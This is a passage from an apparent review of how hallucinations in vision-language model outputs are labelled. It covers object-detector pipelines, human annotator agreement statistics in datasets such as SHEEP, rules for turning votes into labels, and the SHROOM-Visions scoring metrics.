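Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the finer detail that the segmentation tool, SEEM, picks out. On the adversarial subset, the rate at which models appeared to affirm absent objects rose from 45 to 71 percent for InstructBLIP but fell from 50 to 40 percent for MiniGPT-4. Objects missed by SEEM can't fully explain the lower scores, because they would raise this rate for every model.

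### More cautious ways to use detections

Pipelines differ in how they handle an object that the detector doesn't find. The original Woodpecker adds a statement that there is no such object. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) describes a reimplementation that runs Grounding DINO with a threshold of 0.35 and skips any item without a detection. Skipping avoids false alarms when the detector misses an object that is present, but it leaves the system with no direct evidence against an object that is absent.

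*ALOHa* uses detections only as evidence that an object is present. A language model extracts objects from the caption being scored and from human-written reference captions. DETR, an object detector trained on COCO's categories, adds the objects it finds to the reference list. The metric then pairs the caption's objects with reference objects to maximize total similarity in meaning, so an object that DETR misses can still match one from a human caption. Objects with poor matches get low scores, and the lowest score becomes the caption's score.

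Object detections add little to *ALOHa*'s accuracy. On captions with known hallucinations, its lowest-scoring object was a real hallucination 19.55 percent of the time without detections and 20.30 percent with them. Both figures are low partly because the test includes wrong verbs and relations, which the metric doesn't check. With detections alone and no reference captions, *ALOHa* does worse than CLIPScore, a general measure of how well a caption fits an image.

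Another option is to require two detectors to agree, as Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) do with Grounding DINO and YOLO-World in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*. They label an object as hallucinated if neither detector finds it and as factual if both do, and they ignore it if the detectors disagree. Models trained on these labels hallucinated less than models trained on labels from either detector alone. This is only indirect evidence that the labels are better, because the comparison measures the trained models and not the labels.

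Keeping only the labels on which two object detectors agree could reduce wrong flags. If each detector had the error rates of the original illustrative example and their errors were independent, both would miss only about 20 of the 900 present objects, and the share of wrong flags would fall from 59 to 18 percent. However, 239 of the 1,000 mentions would be discarded because the detectors disagreed. Real object detectors probably miss many of the same small or hidden objects, so the true gain will be smaller. The discarded mentions are also likely to be the hard ones. Losing them may be acceptable in training data, but it would bias a measured hallucination rate.

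*DASH* uses a low threshold, because its goal is to collect images that do not contain a given object. Augustin and colleagues start with 50 search queries for each of 380 objects. Some queries are text that a language model wrote to describe scenes likely to mislead a model. Others are generated images, which an optimiser adjusts to minimise

−log p(the model answers "yes") − log(1 − p(the object detector finds the object))

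The queries retrieve real photographs from a web-scale collection. The pipeline runs OWLv2, an open-vocabulary object detector, on each photograph and discards it if any box for the object scores above 0.1. It keeps the remaining images for which the vision-language model's output states that the object is present, then searches for similar images and repeats the checks. For three models, this produced more than 950,000 images.

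Such a low threshold discards many images that really lack the object, but this matters little with billions to search. For each object, the team checked ten of the images found for PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2 percent and its presence was ambiguous in 7.8 percent, far less than among PaliGemma's apparent hallucinations on POPE. This low error rate doesn't carry over to ordinary captions, because *DASH* searches for images that are likely to lack the object, while most objects mentioned in ordinary captions are present.

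### What object detectors overlook

The errors in *DASH* were concentrated in a few categories. OWLv2 missed mountain bikes that were tiny in the picture, and pots and taps in plain view. It failed to recognise plush mice and coloured eggs, and it didn't count vans or trucks as cars. Such errors are systematic, so labelling more images will not average them out. The detector would wrongly flag more hallucinations in a model that often describes toy animals than in an equally accurate model that doesn't.

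Newer models judge separately whether an object is in the image. *SAM 3* (2025) introduces a model that outlines every instance of whatever a short phrase names and gives a separate score for its presence. Its training included phrases naming absent objects, for which an earlier version had wrongly drawn outlines. These examples improved all its results, especially its decisions about presence. Results improved further when the presence score came instead from a second AI model trained to check outlines.

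Detectors can still miss objects that are hard to see. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found that SAM 3's internal features can locate a camouflaged object while its presence score suppresses the detection. A labeling pipeline that relied on that score would mark a correct mention of the object as hallucinated. The paper's system, UNVEIL, reads the location from those features and learns separately whether the object is present.

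Even a perfect object detector can't verify everything a caption says about an object. If the invented kitchen caption had called the toaster red, a correct box around a silver toaster would confirm that a toaster was there but leave its colour unchecked. Counting boxes can help check how many objects there are, and their coordinates can help check relations like "left of", but boxes can't show whether someone is holding a cup or just standing behind it.

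Woodpecker and UniHD therefore pass such questions to other models. On one benchmark, Woodpecker raised LLaVA's colour score from 78 to 155 out of 200, but its position score only from 53 to 55. Yin and colleagues suggest that their question-answering model is weak at judging position and that the language model may not understand box coordinates well. UniHD has no special tool for attributes, so GPT-4V or Gemini answers the attribute questions and then judges the claim using its own answers. Chen and colleagues found very little improvement on attribute hallucinations.

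### Errors shared with the evaluated model

An object detector checks a model best when the two make unrelated errors. But both learn from photographs in which certain objects tend to appear together. If a model mentions an absent keyboard because there is a monitor on the desk, the detector may also be more likely to classify a vague shape there as a keyboard, in which case the hallucination is labeled as correct.

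Woodpecker's results fit this explanation. With mPLUG-Owl, it failed to reject 8 of 150 absent objects when they were chosen at random, but 26 of 150 when they were objects that usually appear with those in the image. Based on the rates in *RePOPE*, errors in COCO's labels could explain up to 8 percentage points of this 12-point difference. The rest is uncertain because each group had only 150 questions.

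Researchers should measure how often an object detector misses hallucinations using objects that models actually hallucinate, because tests on randomly chosen absent objects will make the detector look too reliable. Errors shared by the detector and a model could also distort comparisons between models, because a model whose hallucinations resemble the detector's mistakes would score better than an equally inaccurate model whose hallucinations don't.

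*DASH* misses hallucinations when the vision-language model and the object detector, OWLv2, make the same error. The pipeline keeps an image only if the model reports the object and OWLv2 does not. If both wrongly report the object, the pipeline discards the image as one that contains it. Augustin and colleagues note that their strict threshold could become a limitation when testing the most advanced models.

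## Labels made by human annotators, and how often they disagree

Researchers usually treat human labels as the truth when they test other label sources, because people can check claims that object detectors can't. But two people who read the same answer about the same image often label it differently. How often annotators disagree depends on who they are, what they have to mark and which answers they see.

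### From recruitment to final label

Mickus and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they labelled SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers to questions about images, with 5,000 each in English, French, Italian and Chinese. For each language they recruited twelve annotators, mostly European university students who spoke it at an advanced or native level, and paid them about €15 an hour. One French annotator dropped out. The annotators practised on ten throwaway items, attended a briefing and could consult a shared FAQ or contact the organisers. Each then labelled about 1,250 items in a month, which gave every item three independent judgments.

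Annotators saw the image, the question and the answer. They highlighted the fewest characters that needed changing or deleting to make the answer correct, and gave each highlighted span a type: invention, mischaracterisation, misread text, miscounting or "other". An answer with no highlights counts as free of hallucinations. Nobody resolved disagreements between the three annotators, and the released data include each one's marks and a combined version.

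Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) controlled the labelling much more tightly in *HalDec-Bench*, which has about 104,000 labelled sentences. Crowd workers marked each sentence as correct, incorrect or unknown. The team chose whole sentences because marking spans depends more on the annotator's judgment. "Unknown" covers objects too small to recognise and things a photograph cannot show, such as a smell, and the benchmark leaves these sentences out. Under SHEEP's rules, a claim about a smell would usually count as a hallucination.

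Five annotators labelled 100 images as a trial, and the researchers gave no more work to those who fell below their standard. The trusted annotators then labelled 1,000 to 2,000 images each. The researchers checked every batch of about 200 images and sent poor batches back. They gave trusted annotators' votes more weight, and personally reviewed any sentence that one trusted annotator, or any two annotators, had called incorrect, as well as settling all ambiguous cases.

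For *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025) used a public crowdsourcing platform, where 211 people labelled about 6,900 image descriptions from twelve models. The descriptions average 174 words. Annotators clicked on each wrong word and chose one of six error types. For example, if a caption puts an apple on a table but the apple is somewhere else, the word to click is "on". According to the paper's supplement, anyone could take part, whatever their background or location. The team discarded responses that looked suspicious. The supplement's account of the annotation process gives no figure for agreement between annotators.

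Saito and colleagues audited their labels by re-examining 539 sentences from 100 images, and judged 97 percent of the labels correct. Mickus and colleagues instead measured how often their annotators agreed with each other.

### How often SHEEP's annotators disagree

The simplest thing to agree on is whether an answer contains any hallucination at all, wherever it is and whatever its type. Mickus and colleagues measured this with a free-marginal version of Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement statistics differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa and the standard alpha base it on how often the annotators actually used each label. The free-marginal version assumes that a guesser would use every label equally often, so with two labels, a pair of guessers would disagree half the time. This gives

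α = 1 − D / 0.5 = 1 − 2D

where D is the share of annotator pairs that disagree. Turned around, D = (1 − α)/2, so an alpha of 0.41 means that about 30 percent of pairs disagree.

With three annotators and two possible labels, an item is either unanimous or split two to one. Two of the three pairs of annotators disagree on each split item, so the share of split items is 1.5 × D, where D is the share of pairs that disagree, averaged over all items.

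| Answers | Free-marginal alpha | Pairs that disagree | Items split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly sampled from models | 0.41 | 30% | 44% |
| Selected by a model judge | 0.46 | 27% | 41% |
| Written by people | 0.57 | 22% | 32% |

For more than four in ten randomly sampled answers, then, one annotator disagreed with the other two about whether there was a hallucination.

These answers are a random sample of what the models wrote, but the questions were unusual. Half the source material was designed to provoke hallucinations, for example by asking about things that are not in the picture, and the other half shows oddities such as three-legged cats. Disagreement may be lower for everyday photographs. For the second group, a model judge labelled the outputs first, and the team used its labels to pick a more even mix of error types. For the third, writers deliberately put one mistake into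 each answer, and it had to be discoverable from the image alone. This probably explains much of the third group's higher agreement.

Agreement also varied between the five models that wrote the answers. Alpha was 0.50 for Gemma3 and 0.30 for Qwen3-VL, which means 25 and 35 percent of pairs disagreed. The other three models fell between 0.43 and 0.49. The same group of annotators labelled all five models' answers, so the difference probably comes from the answers themselves. Model size doesn't explain it, because the four smaller models are all about the same size and still range from 0.30 to 0.49. A hallucination rate for Qwen3-VL is therefore based on less reliable labels than one for Gemma3.

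French had the lowest alpha, at 0.32, compared with 0.46 for Italian, 0.47 for English and 0.50 for Chinese. This gap is harder to interpret because different people labelled each language. Only eleven people labelled the French data, so a few unusually strict or lenient annotators could have caused the gap.

### Agreement on the type and the span

Annotators can agree that an answer is hallucinated and still disagree about the type of hallucination. Where all the annotators found a hallucination, alpha for its type was 0.43 in randomly sampled answers, 0.50 in judge-selected ones and 0.63 in human-written ones. If an annotator had marked several spans, the team used only the type of the first. Using the longest span instead gave lower agreement.

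When annotators chose a different error type from the one the writer had intended or the judge had predicted, many of the mismatches were between invention and mischaracterisation. Under SHEEP's guidelines, describing a van as a bus is mischaracterisation, while mentioning a bus when none is visible is invention. An annotator who doesn't realise that "bus" refers to the van will choose invention.

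Mickus and colleagues compared spans by dividing the amount of text both annotators marked by the amount at least one marked. In judge-selected answers, this overlap averaged 0.42, or 0.31 if the types also had to match.

The overlap between annotators can be low even when they agree on the substance. For example, one French answer in the dataset describes a black sheep grazing with its head down, and all three annotators marked this as invented. One highlighted four short phrases, including "mouton noir" (black sheep) and "brouter l'herbe" (grazing on the grass), another highlighted two longer stretches, and the third highlighted almost the whole answer. Their average overlap is 0.59.

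The agreement figures for presence, type and span are on different scales, so they don't show which task is hardest. The presence figure is a free-marginal alpha, the type figure is a standard alpha, and the span figure is an overlap score that isn't corrected for chance.

### The same raw agreement at different prevalence

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items, agree on 900 of them, and each mark the same share of items as hallucinated. The table shows how their kappa changes with that share.

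| Share marked by each | Both mark | They disagree | Both pass | Kappa | Free-marginal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 450 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 150 | 100 | 750 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 50 | 100 | 850 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0 | 100 | 900 | −0.05 | 0.80 |

At 10 percent, chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement, so 90 percent is only a modest improvement.

Mickus and colleagues chose the free-marginal version because their three groups of answers contain different shares of hallucinations, and kappa or a standard alpha would have mixed differences in prevalence with differences in agreement. But the free-marginal version can be high even when the marks are useless as hallucination labels. In the last row, the annotators never mark the same item, and the statistic is still 0.80. Kappa is more informative for someone who wants to use the marks, while raw agreement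 or the free-marginal version is better for comparing samples with different prevalence.

SHEEP's 0.41 would also be lower on the standard scale, because most judgments of the randomly sampled answers were "no hallucination". If 30 percent had been "hallucination", for example, the same disagreement would give a standard alpha of about 0.30.

In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a text-only benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, the choice of agreement statistic changes the conclusion. Two native speakers labelled outputs from six language models as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. They agreed on 94.0 percent of Qwen3-235B's outputs and 91.5 percent of GPT-4.1's. The paper takes Qwen's high agreement as a sign that people easily recognise its clear fabrications, while stronger models produce more borderline cases. But Qwen had the lowest kappa of the six models, at 0.58, and GPT-4.1 had the highest,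 at 0.84.

Reporting a second agreement statistic alongside kappa guards against distortion by prevalence. *CrossHallu* (2026), which is also text-only, reports both kappa and AC1, which is less sensitive to prevalence. Both were 0.82, so prevalence had not distorted the result.

### Studies with higher agreement

Several studies report much higher agreement than SHEEP. Kogilathota and colleagues had three experts independently label 200 of their examples, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.89. In *ClinHallu*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) split models' reasoning about medical images into three stages: reading the image, recalling medical knowledge and combining the two. Two evaluators with medical backgrounds labelled each stage for a tenth of the benchmark. In an older study, *Models See Hallucinations*, Liu and Wan (2023) hired three graduate students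 to label video captions because earlier work had found low agreement among crowd workers.

The last column of the next table converts each result into the share of annotator pairs that disagree.

| Labels | Unit | Annotators | Reported agreement | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHEEP, random answers | whole answer | 3 per item, mostly students | free-marginal alpha 0.41 | 30% |
| HALP | whole answer | 3 experts | Fleiss' kappa 0.89 | 2–6% |
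| ClinHallu, image reading | one stage of reasoning | 2 with medical backgrounds | kappa 0.86 | 7% |
| ClinHallu, combining | one stage of reasoning | 2 with medical backgrounds | kappa 0.82 | 9% |
| ActivityNet videos | sentence | 3 graduate students | alpha 0.65 | about 18% |
| ActivityNet videos | word | 3 graduate students | alpha 0.56 | about 11% |

The HALP figure is a range because it depends on how many of the 200 examples were hallucinated. It would be 2 percent if a tenth were hallucinated and nearly 6 percent if half were. The video figures are estimates based on the share of sentences and words marked wrong in the final labels.

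Even on a common scale, SHEEP's annotators disagreed several times as often as the HALP and ClinHallu annotators, probably in part because their tasks differed. Two-thirds of the questions in HALP's dataset have yes-or-no answers, so judging a response often means checking one word. ClinHallu labels a stage as hallucinated by comparing it with a reference version of the same stage. SHEEP's annotators had no reference and had to check every claim in a free-form answer against an unusual picture.

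Annotators with medical training also disagree. Oli, Acharya and colleagues (2026) built *SAGE*, a dataset of endoscopy images from a hospital in Nepal (not the captioning study of the same name). Three medical experts independently annotated 100 of the images. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51 for the anatomical landmark in view, 0.53 for the section of the gut, 0.62 for abnormalities, 0.69 for instruments and 0.76 for the number of polyps. Only the last two passed 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The polyp figure is higher partly because alpha on a numerical scale treats close counts as a smaller disagreement than distant ones.

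These experts were deciding what an image shows, not whether a text about it is hallucinated, but the second judgment depends on the first. If experts can't agree that an image shows the pylorus, the outlet of the stomach, they are unlikely to agree on whether a caption that mentions it is hallucinated. The dataset also includes hallucination labels, which two medical experts made by marking and correcting descriptions that GPT-4o had written. Three senior gastroenterologists then reviewed the annotations.

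Kappa also depends on the share of hallucinations in the sample. For ClinHallu's combining stage, raw agreement was 91.0 percent and kappa was 0.82, which is possible only if the evaluators marked about half the items as hallucinated. Across the whole benchmark, ten of the eleven models hallucinated at this stage less than 20 percent of the time on average, so the labelled subset seems to have contained an unusually high share of hallucinations. If the evaluators had marked only a tenth of the items, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.50.

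Agreement also depends on the unit being labeled, but this effect is easy to confuse with that of prevalence. In Liu and Wan's ActivityNet captions, alpha fell from 0.74 for paragraphs to 0.65 for sentences and 0.56 for words. In a second set, of cooking-video captions, it fell from 0.78 for paragraphs to 0.77 for sentences and 0.69 for words. Liu and Wan attribute the low word-level figures to greater uncertainty and ambiguity. But a standard alpha falls as errors become rarer, and only 14 percent of the words in the ActivityNet captions contained errors, compared with 53 percent of the sentences. By the estimates in the table, annotators disagreed on a smaller share of words than of sentences.

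Their explanation still has some merit. When one annotator marked a sentence as wrong, another did too about 83 percent of the time, compared with only about 62 percent for words. The paragraph figure isn't comparable with either, because annotators scored paragraphs from 1 to 5 and alpha counted close scores as partial agreement.

Finally, annotators may have had help in reaching agreement. Liu and Wan checked their students' work several times, suggested improvements and accepted only annotations that passed every check. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it also means the alphas partly measure how well the students learned the researchers' preferences. SHEEP's annotators shared an FAQ but were not repeatedly corrected in this way.

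Some teams let annotators confer after measuring agreement. In *HalluVerse25* (2025), a text-only dataset, two native speakers in each of three languages compared original sentences with versions edited to contain errors. Even with both versions to compare, they reached kappas of only 0.72 to 0.81. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a single label. The agreed labels may well be better than either annotator's own, but the kappas measure agreement before the discussion.

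### Errors that every annotator overlooks

An agreement statistic registers an error only when annotators differ about it. Suppose each annotator has a probability m of overlooking a particular hallucination, independently of the others. Two annotators will then disagree about it with probability 2m(1 − m):

- m = 10 percent (an obvious error): they disagree 18 percent of the time.
- m = 50 percent: they disagree 50 percent of the time.
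- m = 90 percent (a very subtle error): they disagree 18 percent of the time.

The subtlest errors cause as little disagreement as the most obvious ones, because all the annotators miss them. If annotators noticed none of a model's mistakes, they would agree perfectly and its measured hallucination rate would be zero.

Each human-written answer in SHEEP contains a planted mistake, so these answers can help estimate how often annotators miss hallucinations. About 22 percent of annotator pairs disagreed on whether these answers contained any hallucination. If all the mistakes were equally easy to overlook, each annotator must have left about 12 percent of them unmarked. If some were harder to spot than others, the average must be higher, assuming that annotators caught more than half. Some of the unmarked mistakes may not have been oversights, because Mickus and colleagues note that people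 often differ on what counts as a hallucination. Annotators may overlook more mistakes in model output, since the human writers were required to make theirs discoverable.

Annotators can also make the same error because they rely on the same reference. A model wrote ClinHallu's reference reasoning, and a model judge checked only that each reference was complete and supported the known answer. A reference could misdescribe a scan and still lead to the right answer. Two clinicians who relied on it would agree on the wrong label.

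Saito and colleagues' review rule can catch a hallucination that only one trusted annotator noticed, which a simple majority vote would miss. But if no annotator flags a sentence, the researchers will look at it only if it comes up in one of their batch checks.

Missed errors are a growing concern because, as Saito and colleagues found, the errors of recent models are often hard to see at first glance. Annotators marked 26.6 percent of sentences from ShareGPT, an older captioning model, as incorrect, but only 6.5 percent of those from GPT-5. Most of that drop is probably due to GPT-5 making fewer errors, but some could be due to annotators missing subtler ones.

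The audit found that 3 percent of labels were wrong, which is small compared with the share of ShareGPT's sentences marked incorrect. If the same error rate applied to GPT-5's captions, there would be almost half as many wrong labels as sentences marked incorrect. The audit also would not reveal errors that the researchers who ran it had overlooked, because they had settled the difficult cases too.

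## Ambiguous scenes and how disagreement becomes a label

When two annotators disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or the item may have no single right label. An annotator who overlooked a knife will usually change their label once a colleague points to it. Pointing doesn't resolve a disagreement about whether a teddy bear counts as a bear, because both annotators have already seen the toy.

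For *FaithBench*, a text-only benchmark, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people label summaries written by ten language models. The annotators first worked alone, and their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements, with encouragement to keep their original labels if they felt confident, and agreement rose sharply. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that even experienced professionals miss hallucinations. Some disagreement remained after the discussion, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.748 even for the clearest labels.

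In *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) had five people judge each of 4,000 short texts, such as translations and definitions. The annotators split three to two on 29 to 32 percent of them. If every text had a clear answer and annotators erred independently, each annotator would have to misjudge more than one text in five to produce that many splits. The organisers reviewed 200 judgments from ten annotators, including the five fastest, and could reconstruct a sensible reason for every one. This test is lenient, but it suggests carelessness caused only part of the disagreement.

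### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some disagreements are about what a category includes. For one text in the 2024 task, the label depended on whether "cigarette" covers anything people smoke or only tobacco. The teddy bear is a similar case for images. In such cases, the annotators agree on what they see, and a project can settle the disagreement by choosing a rule.

A rule about words doesn't help with barely visible objects. A dark shape behind a café window may be a person or a coat on a hook, and the photograph doesn't show which it is. *RePOPE* relabelled POPE and put both problems into one "ambiguous" class, which covered 13.8 percent of POPE's "yes" labels.

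Other claims go beyond what a photograph can show directly. SHEEP's guidelines have annotators mark factual claims that they cannot verify from the image, but not plausible inferences from visible evidence. They include these examples:

- "This is a street in Paris": no mark if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.
- "The man is a teacher": mark "teacher", unless the image makes it very clear, for example by showing him in front of a class.
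- "This restaurant serves Mexican food": mark "Mexican" if no food or sign in the picture points to it.
- "He looks sad because he lost his job": no mark if the picture shows his expression, a termination notice and a box of office belongings.

These rules still depend on what the annotator knows. A person who recognises a skyline can verify a city's name that someone else would call a guess. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, examined SHEEP's labels and found that annotators had marked some locations that the model had inferred correctly from the image, as well as some general knowledge that was true but hard to check.

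Hedged claims are even harder to label. Mickus and colleagues write in the SHEEP paper that expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like" are not hallucinations, because hedging is desirable. Under the more specific annotator guidelines, annotators should leave the hedge unmarked but judge the claim that follows it. If no class is visible, the whole phrase "he might be a teacher" seems acceptable under the paper's short version, but an annotator following the guidelines would mark "teacher".

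In one SHEEP answer about a protest banner, annotators marked one hedged claim but not another. Nobody marked the model's claim that the writing "might suggest a critical stance". All three annotators marked "positive" in its claim that a smiley face was "potentially symbolizing positive values or demands". They had all marked "smiley" too, so they probably thought that the face wasn't smiling and that the hedge didn't make the claim acceptable.

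Finally, annotators can disagree about which words contain an error, as with SHEEP's black sheep. In the banner answer, two annotators marked a long phrase about mathematical symbols as an "other" error, while the third apparently marked only two pieces of it, as misread text. SHEEP's rule is to mark the fewest characters that would need changing and to prefer content words, but there can be more than one smallest correction. If a caption says that a cat is chasing a dog and the reverse is true, an annotator could mark the verb or both animals.

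Wada and colleagues give the example of "revealing several books", where only "books" is wrong. If a hallucination detector marks the whole phrase and the annotator marked only "books", exact matching gives the detector no credit. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), a text-only study whose annotators often disagreed on span boundaries, uses partial credit instead. Recall is the average share of each annotated span that the prediction covers, and precision is the average share of each predicted span that the annotation covers. If each word in the example is one token, recall is 1, precision is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. Dividing the number of characters both marked by the number either marked would give 5/23, or about 0.22.

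### Turning three judgments into one label

Suppose a photograph shows a man writing on a whiteboard, with no students in view. A model calls him a teacher, and one of three annotators marks the word as a hallucination. The table shows the final label under six rules. Its last column shows the results of applying each rule to 100 answers, of which 35 have no marks, 26 have marks from one annotator, 18 from two and 21 from all three.

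| Rule | Label for the teacher answer | Hallucination rate in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Drop items with a split vote | none | 38% (21 of 56) |
| Majority vote | supported | 39% |
| Any annotator | hallucinated | 65% |
| Discussion | depends on the reasons | 21–65% |
| Extra "questionable" class | questionable | 21%, plus 44% questionable |
| Soft label | 0.33 | 42% (average label) |

The division between 26 and 18 is invented, but the other proportions are realistic. About 44 percent of SHEEP's randomly sampled answers had a split vote. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a SHEEP-based competition for hallucination detectors. Its results imply that about 35 percent of the randomly sampled test answers had no marks. The choice of rule can therefore change a measured hallucination rate by tens of percentage points, even when the model and annotators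 stay the same.

Dropping items on which annotators disagree removes hard cases, as *RePOPE* does by excluding ambiguous questions. It can also favour a model that makes many borderline claims, since those claims are left out of its score.

The any-annotator rule misses fewer hallucinations than majority vote but wrongly marks more supported answers. Suppose each annotator misses 12 percent of hallucinations, the rate estimated earlier for SHEEP's planted mistakes, and wrongly marks 5 percent of supported answers. If these errors are independent, a majority vote of three annotators misses 4 percent of hallucinations and wrongly marks 0.7 percent of supported answers. With the same annotators, the any-annotator rule misses 0.2 percent and wrongly marks 14 percent. It is useful for finding subtle hallucinations if someone reviews the marks afterwards.

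Under either rule, the label for an ambiguous item can change with the panel of annotators. If a third of all possible annotators would mark "teacher" as a hallucination, a new panel of three would label it a hallucination 26 percent of the time by majority vote and 70 percent of the time under the any-annotator rule.

This instability also limits what a score can measure. In the 2024 task, the best systems disagreed with the majority label on 15 to 19 percent of items. The organisers point out that a system would do about that well by getting the clear items right and guessing on the close votes. The best systems may not have worked this way, but further gains in accuracy would still partly reflect better predictions of how a small panel happened to vote.

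Discussion is the only rule in the table that uses the annotators' reasons. If the annotator who marked "teacher" noticed a visitor's badge, the others might change their minds. But if they disagree about how much evidence the word needs, the label may depend only on who argues most persuasively.

### What an extra class adds

Bao and colleagues gave their annotators two classes between a consistent summary and an "unwanted" hallucination. A *questionable* passage is one that people could reasonably classify differently. "Teacher" would probably fall in this class. A *benign* passage is clearly a hallucination because the source doesn't support it, but common sense or world knowledge does, and a reader would accept it. "Lisbon" in the kitchen caption would be benign if the reader didn't mind the extra information.

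The classes show differences between models that a yes-or-no label would miss. For unwanted hallucinations alone, GPT-4o had a rate of 39 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 49 percent, the fourth lowest of the ten models. With questionable and benign hallucinations included, the rates were 66 and 84 percent, and Claude, which had added an unusual amount of benign material, fell to joint seventh. These rates are high because the benchmark contains only summaries on which automatic hallucination detectors disagreed. Each model has only about 60 summaries, so small differences in rank mean little.

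Adding a "questionable" class doesn't remove disagreement, because annotators also disagree about what is questionable. Alpha was 0.748 for consistent versus unwanted summaries, but 0.58 when "questionable" was included as a class. The second figure also covers harder summaries, which accounts for part of the drop.

### How SHROOM-Visions scores soft labels

A soft label keeps the vote as a fraction. In SHROOM-Visions, every character in an answer has a value r, the share of annotators who marked it. A competing system receives the image, the question and the answer, and predicts a value r̂ for each character, along with the type of hallucination. Vázquez and colleagues score the predictions in three ways:

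- *Correlation* is the Spearman rank correlation between r and r̂ within an answer. It is high if the system gives higher values to the characters that more annotators marked.
- *Label-sensitive correlation* repeats this separately for each type of hallucination that the annotators or the system used, and averages the results. Finding the right characters but choosing the wrong type lowers the score.
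- *Intersection over union* (IoU) ignores the size of the values. It divides the number of characters with both r > 0 and r̂ > 0 by the number with either, so one annotator's mark counts as much as three.

Rank correlation is undefined if every character has the same value, for example when no annotator marked anything. In that case, the score is 1 if the system and the annotators agree on whether the answer contains a hallucination, and 0 otherwise.

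Suppose the model wrote "The teacher is holding a red pen" but the pen is blue. Of three annotators, one marks "teacher" and all three mark "red". The next table gives the scores for five possible predictions.

| Prediction | Correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| "teacher" 0.33, "red" 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| both 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| "teacher" 1, "red" 0.33 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| "red" 1, "teacher" unmarked | 0.62 | 0.30 |
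| no marks | 0 | 0 |

Vázquez and colleagues say the correlation rewards systems whose confidence mirrors the annotators' agreement. In this example, it does so only weakly. Ranking the two marked words in the wrong order lowers the correlation by only 0.05, because most of the sentence is unmarked and the system still separates the marked words from the rest. Leaving the disputed word unmarked lowers it by 0.38, even though two of the three annotators also left it unmarked.

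Disputed marks are also the most common. Ehsan and colleagues found that 80 to 86 percent of the hallucinated characters, depending on the language, were marked by only one of three annotators. If all answers were pooled, a system that predicted the majority label perfectly would therefore cover only 14 to 20 percent of the characters that count towards IoU. In practice, IoU measures whether a system can predict what at least one of the three annotators might mark.

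### What the competition found

Twenty-seven teams made 623 submissions. The best scores in the four languages averaged 0.58 for correlation, 0.46 for label-sensitive correlation and 0.51 for IoU. A baseline that marked nothing scored 0.155 on all three metrics in English and about 0.255 in Chinese. These scores match the shares of test answers without any marks, because the baseline gets credit only on those answers.

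The rankings were uncertain. Vázquez and colleagues resampled the test set 25,000 times and recalculated every team's place. The team ranked first for English on label-sensitive correlation had a 95 percent interval from 1st to 10th place, and the fifth-place team's interval ran from 1st to 15th. Rankings also changed with the type of test item.

However, the intervals may exaggerate the uncertainty. The English correlation score for the baseline that marks nothing is a proportion of 1,201 answers. Ordinary resampling of that many independent answers would give an interval of about 0.13 to 0.18, but the reported interval is 0.03 to 0.30. The resampling must have added variation from another source, perhaps by drawing much smaller samples. Small differences between neighbouring teams are still weak evidence, but the leading teams may be easier to separate from the middle of the table than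 the intervals suggest.

Across the four languages, systems also predicted "no hallucination" much more often than it appeared in the annotators' labels (34.9 percent versus 18.5 percent). Vázquez and colleagues point out that their metrics don't directly assess whether a system was right to mark nothing.

The two figures measure slightly different things, so the gap isn't necessarily a sign of excessive caution. An annotation is empty only if all three people left the answer unmarked. In the earlier example, 35 of the 100 answers have empty annotations, but a majority vote would leave 61 unmarked. A system that behaved like a typical annotator would also leave more answers unmarked than three annotators whose marks are combined.

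### Disagreement among models

Ehsan and colleagues, whose system came first in three of the four languages, had five model judges mark the answers separately. The system marked a character if at least two judges had marked it. Requiring three votes lowered every score on the final test, which makes sense given that most marks in the reference come from a single person.

They then compared the committee's votes with the annotators' marks. On average, 0.11 annotators marked a character that no judge flagged, and 2.07 marked a character that all five judges flagged. The average rose with every additional vote. The correlation between the two counts was 0.39 for characters and 0.51 for whole answers. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that disagreement among the models correlates with disagreement among people.

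Their averages suggest this but don't quite establish it. On average, 1.2 annotators marked each character with three votes. That could mean that one annotator in three usually objected, as the conclusion requires. It could also mean that all three annotators marked 40 percent of these characters and none marked the rest, in which case the models disagreed about characters on which the annotators all agreed.

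The judges also weren't independent of the annotators. Four had been trained on SHEEP labels, including how many annotators had marked each span, and the fifth had labelled examples in its prompt. Even so, about 45 percent of all the annotators' marks fell on characters that none of the five judges flagged. Disagreement among judges can help decide which items deserve more human attention, but an item may still be ambiguous when all the judges agree.

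A single model's stated confidence was a poor guide to annotator agreement. In *SKstars at SHROOM-Visions* (Athar, Ahsan and Jung, 2026), a large model without special training gave full confidence to 98.8 percent of the spans it marked, whereas all three annotators had marked only 8.1 percent of the spans in the English training data. A smaller model trained on those data erred in the other direction, giving 93.9 percent of its spans the lowest value.

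### Keeping disagreement or writing a firmer rule

The main argument for soft labels is that they preserve information. A majority vote gives the same label to an answer that no annotator marked and one that a third of them marked. If a model's users disagree in the same way, an evaluation should probably distinguish between the two answers. Keeping the individual votes also lets later researchers choose their own rule for combining them, which they can't do if a dataset contains only majority labels.

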